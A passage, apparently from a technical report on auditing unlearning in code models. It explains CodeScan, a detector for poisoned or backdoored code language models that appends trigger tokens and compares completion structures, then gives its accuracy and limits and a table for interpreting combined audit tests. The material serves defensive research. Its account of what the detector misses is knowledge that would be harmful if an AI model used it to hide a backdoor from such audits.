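To use CodeScan, the user chooses a type of flaw and supplies harmless prompts for tasks where it could occur. CodeScan adds a candidate token to the end of every prompt, collects the completions, and repeats this with other tokens. It compares the completions by their syntax trees, so different variable names don't hide a shared structure. If the same structure keeps appearing, a language model checks it for the chosen flaw. If the check finds the flaw, CodeScan reports the code model as poisoned.

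The researchers tested CodeScan on 117 models with three flaw types and four kinds of attack. Its accuracy was above 97%, and its average F1 score was about 0.98. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged models that were poisoned, with recall, the share of poisoned models that CodeScan flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An average F1 of 0.98 means average precision and average recall are each at least 0.96. As with membership tests, precision would be lower if few of the models were poisoned.

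CodeScan can find only the flaw types that the user names, and it has been tested on only three. It looks for a pattern that a model repeats across many prompts, and one ordinary insecure function in the training data is unlikely to cause such a pattern. A clean model that habitually joins strings might trigger a false alarm. In an unlearning audit, a positive result is evidence of a recurring flaw, but it cannot identify the training data that caused it.

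### Combining the results

The table shows which conclusions the three kinds of test support together. A membership trace means that the forgotten function's score on the unlearned model is higher or lower than its scores on retrained models by more than chance would explain. Recovery means that testers got more of the function from the unlearned model than they could from a retrained one. The last test is whether the unlearned model still writes working code that contains the flaw.

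| Membership trace | Function recovered | Flaw written | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlearning failed. Other training code may also be responsible for the flaw. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The output is safe on the tested tasks, but the function's influence remains in the model. |
| Yes | No | Yes | A lower loss than in retrained models suggests incomplete unlearning, and a higher loss suggests over-unlearning. The flaw needs separate treatment. |
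| Yes | No | No | The loss has the same meaning as in the row above, but the output is safe on the tested tasks. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Unlearning failed, and the membership test missed it. |
| No | Yes | No | The method hid the function without removing it. A tester who skipped the recovery test would wrongly pass the model. |
| No | No | Yes | The results are consistent with successful unlearning. The model may have learned the flaw from other code or copied it from the prompt. |
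| No | No | No | The results are consistent with successful unlearning and safe output, but only for the recovery methods and tasks that the tester tried. |
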